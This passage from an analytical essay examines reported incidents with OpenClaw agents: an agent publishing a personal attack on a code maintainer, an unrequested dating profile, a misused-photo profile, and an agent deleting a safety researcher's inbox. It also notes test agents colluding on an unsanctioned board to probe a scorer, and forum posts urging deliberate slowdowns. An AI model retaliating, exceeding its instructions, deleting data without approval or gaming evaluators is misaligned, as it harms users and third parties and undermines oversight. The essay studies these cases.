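The evidence against a human impostor is strong. Shambaugh reconstructed the account's activity from GitHub data, using a method suggested by a reader, Robert Lehmann. The account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours from Tuesday evening to Friday morning, and the attack appeared eight hours in. One person could hardly have kept this up by hand. The agent's posts also appeared too quickly for a person to have done the research, and they read like machine-written text, while the owner's later statement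 contained spelling mistakes and used a different kind of apostrophe. Shambaugh still left a 5 percent chance of an impostor, partly because nothing like this had happened before, and partly because a study from Tsinghua University had estimated that people posing as bots produced 54 percent of the activity on Moltbook.

Most of this evidence does not help determine whether the agent or its owner chose to retaliate. The owner could have messaged the agent at any time, and an agent given a one-line order to hit back would have written the same kind of text at the same speed during the same 59 hours.

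Some circumstances suggest that the agent acted alone. It apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if its owner had wanted to cause trouble. There was little reason to expect the story to spread. The attack also stayed online after the apology, which suggests that nobody was looking after the blog. The remaining evidence is what the owner and the agent said. The owner had reason to play down their part, and the agent's comments were confused. In one, it wrote that it had not received guidance to stop arguing until after the incident, but it also seemed to say that it had deployed itself and given itself that guidance.

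Other circumstances make it more likely that the owner was involved. The owner waited six days to come forward, apologised only half-heartedly in Shambaugh's view, and could have invented the whole statement, including the persona file. A commenter on Shambaugh's last post thought the attack's tone differed too much from that of the agent's other writing, and suspected the owner was playing a role through it. The owner may also have had a financial motive, because somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent an hour or two after the story began to spread on Hacker News, though Shambaugh thinks unconnected opportunists probably did it.

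Shambaugh may therefore be too confident that the agent acted alone. He considers this nearly four times as likely as the owner having directed it, but that ratio depends heavily on two unreliable witnesses. The agent's session transcripts would probably answer the question, but when Shambaugh made his estimate, he only had logs of the agent's activity on GitHub.

He argues that whether the owner ordered the attack matters less than people think. Either a person can now order a personal attack cheaply and without leaving a trace, or software can start one by itself, and the target suffers in both cases. This is reasonable from the target's point of view, but the answer matters for predicting what other agents will do. If the owner ordered the attack, the case shows an agent obeying a hostile person. If the agent acted alone, a mildly combative persona and one rejection may be enough to set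 off an attack.

### Whether Moltbook changed the agent

Shambaugh divides the 75 percent between two versions of events without saying how much he assigns to each. In one, the owner wrote the combative persona file and the attack resulted from carelessness. In the other, the agent gradually rewrote the file itself. He thinks the truth is probably in between, with some lines from the owner and some from the agent.

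The second version may involve Moltbook. A Hacker News commenter quotes the owner as saying they had connected the agent to the forum early on and assumed its files had drifted there. The owner could not say when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech entered the file.

If the owner is right, time on a forum for agents helped turn a coding assistant into one that attacked a stranger. The evidence for this is weak. The free-speech line misspells "amendment", and Shambaugh thinks it sounds as if a person wrote it. The file also instructs the agent to tell its user whenever it changes the file, so the owner should have heard about any edits. The owner offered the explanation after the attack, when it was convenient to blame the forum, and the commenter who quoted it thought it sounded like an excuse. In the quoted passage, the owner doesn't identify any post, hostile or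 friendly, as the source of the change.

Dated copies of the file could test this idea. If the line about not standing down appeared just after a visit to Moltbook, the transcript of that visit would show what the agent had read. Shambaugh asked for the file's history. The agent later published its own copy, which matched the owner's except that the last several lines were missing. That copy was made after the attack, so it cannot show when any line first appeared.

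### Dating profiles that people had not asked for

In the weeks after Moltbook opened, programmers built Moltmatch.com, an experimental dating site where agents look for partners. An AFP story in the Taipei Times (2026) reports that the company Nectar AI then made its own version, Moltmatch.xyz, where agents seek partners for their creators.

An OpenClaw user identified as Luo told AFP that he wanted to explore what his agent could do and had instructed it to join Moltbook "and other platforms". He then discovered that it was screening potential dates for him. He had no matches when AFP spoke to him.

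Luo had not asked for a dating profile, but his instruction arguably covered one, since a dating site for agents is another platform and he had given the agent no reason to treat it differently from a forum. The agent seems to have created the profile because it interpreted a vague instruction broadly, and there was no sign of hostility. It would not have needed shell access in principle either, since an agent that can register on one website can usually register on another. The profile could still have been serious for somebody with a partner, because the agent was presenting its owner to strangers as single.

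AFP found a worse case on Moltmatch.xyz. "June Wu", the third "most wanted" profile on the site with nine matches, used photographs of June Chong, a freelance model in Malaysia. The Star's *Hot bots* (2026), another printing of the AFP story, quotes Chong saying she felt "very vulnerable" because she had not given her consent. She had no AI agent, did not use dating apps, and wanted the site to take the profile down.

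The Standard's *Hot bots AI agents create surprise dating accounts for humans* adds that Andy Chun, a professor of digital innovation, thinks a person had probably linked an agent to a fake X account. If he is right, a person misused Chong's pictures and the agent only made the deception easier. The three newspapers printed the same agency report, so they count as one source for both cases.

### The mailbox of a safety researcher

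Summer Yue is Meta's director of alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. On 23 February she wrote on X that she had told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting and then watched it "speedrun deleting" her inbox. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reproduces the post. She could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac Mini that hosted it. Afterwards the agent apologised and promised it would not happen again.

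Yue had tried the agent in a pilot beforehand. According to Fortune (2026), she had given it prompts such as "Check with me". Her main inbox was apparently too large for the same approach. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, the context window filled up and OpenClaw compressed the session to make room, a process called compaction. This presumably removed her instruction to ask first. Yue had also deleted every instruction to be proactive that she could find in the agent's files, but did not know whether she had missed one.

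Her safeguard was therefore only a sentence in the agent's context window. An approval gate on deletions would still have applied after compaction. The agent's promise could be lost in the same way as her instruction, unless the agent wrote the new rule into one of its workspace files.

Running the agent on a Mac Mini did not protect the mailbox, and the machine was out of reach when its user needed to stop the agent. An error caused the incident, and no account of it mentions the agent making hostile statements.

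Accounts differ on how much mail she lost. Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, said at the Mobile World Congress trade fair in Barcelona that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox", according to Fortune. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an incident monitor entry with an AI-written summary, puts the loss at hundreds of emails. AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* records only that the agent reportedly tried to delete emails. Yue herself described the deletion of her inbox but gave no number.

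### Whether hostile talk came first

The four cases differ in their causes, and none began with a known threat.

| Case | Known hostile talk beforehand | Access that made it possible | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Shambaugh | None before the rejection | A GitHub account, which also hosted the blog | Persona and an inattentive owner, or the owner's order |
| Luo's dating profile | None | Ability to register on websites | A vague instruction, interpreted broadly |
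| The "June Wu" profile | None | Probably a fake X account | An outsider who used Chong's photographs |
| Yue's mailbox | None | Connection to her email | Error after an instruction was lost |

Anyone watching Moltbook for threats would therefore have had no warning of these incidents. At least two of the agents had some link to the forum, since MJ Rathbun's owner had connected it early on and Luo had told his agent to join. But no documented harm in these four cases followed from a hostile Moltbook post. The closest is the guess by MJ Rathbun's owner, which concerns the forum's general influence on a persona file.

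Agents can also cause harm together without any apparent ill will towards people. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's test agents had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board and that many of them had joined a real attack, apparently to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### What incident reports miss

Four cases are too few to show how often such things happen, and these four are known because they got publicity. Shambaugh has a blog and enough technical knowledge to investigate an agent, and Yue's job made her story attractive to journalists. A shop owner whose agent deleted a week of orders would probably restore a backup and tell nobody. Hostile behaviour is also more likely to make the news than a dull mistake, so press coverage may overstate its share of all incidents.

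Some harmful acts are hard to notice. If an agent followed the advice of certain Moltbook posts and deliberately slowed its replies, its owner would probably blame the software. If an agent obeyed a planted command, its owner might discover weeks later that a stranger had used their account, and would have no reason to suspect a forum post. Incident reports are therefore especially likely to miss harm from posts that work as instructions.

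The number of agents in use is also unknown, so the four cases could fit very different incident rates. For example, using invented figures, suppose the four cases are all the incidents reported in one month. If one incident in ten becomes public and 500,000 agents are running, there were 40 incidents, or one for every 12,500 agents. If only one in a thousand becomes public and 50,000 agents are running, there were 4,000, or about one for every 12 agents.

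False reports can distort the picture in the other direction, because people may invent stories about agents for reasons such as getting attention or selling cryptocurrency. Yue's account is more credible than an anonymous screenshot because she risked her professional reputation by admitting an embarrassing mistake under her own name.

Incident databases do little to correct these problems, because they mostly record other people's reports. AI Incident Database's *matplotlib* says that MJ Rathbun "allegedly" published the attack, and it relies on Shambaugh's account. Its summary also refers to "his" pull request, which could lead a reader to think the rejected code was Shambaugh's. The summary in the OECD entry doesn't make clear where its figure of "hundreds" of emails came from. Several database entries and news stories about one incident may add no independent evidence.

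It is often impossible to verify who owns an OpenClaw agent, because nobody has to register one that runs on a home computer. Before MJ Rathbun's owner appeared, Shambaugh asked anyone who claimed the agent to prove it by sending him a unique key and then publishing the same key from one of its accounts. This test shows who controls an account, but not who ordered a particular post. The owner showed that they could publish on the agent's blog, which supports their claim to the agent but doesn't confirm their story.

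Shambaugh asked the owner to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account then became inactive. He also asked GitHub not to delete the account, to preserve the public record of its activity.
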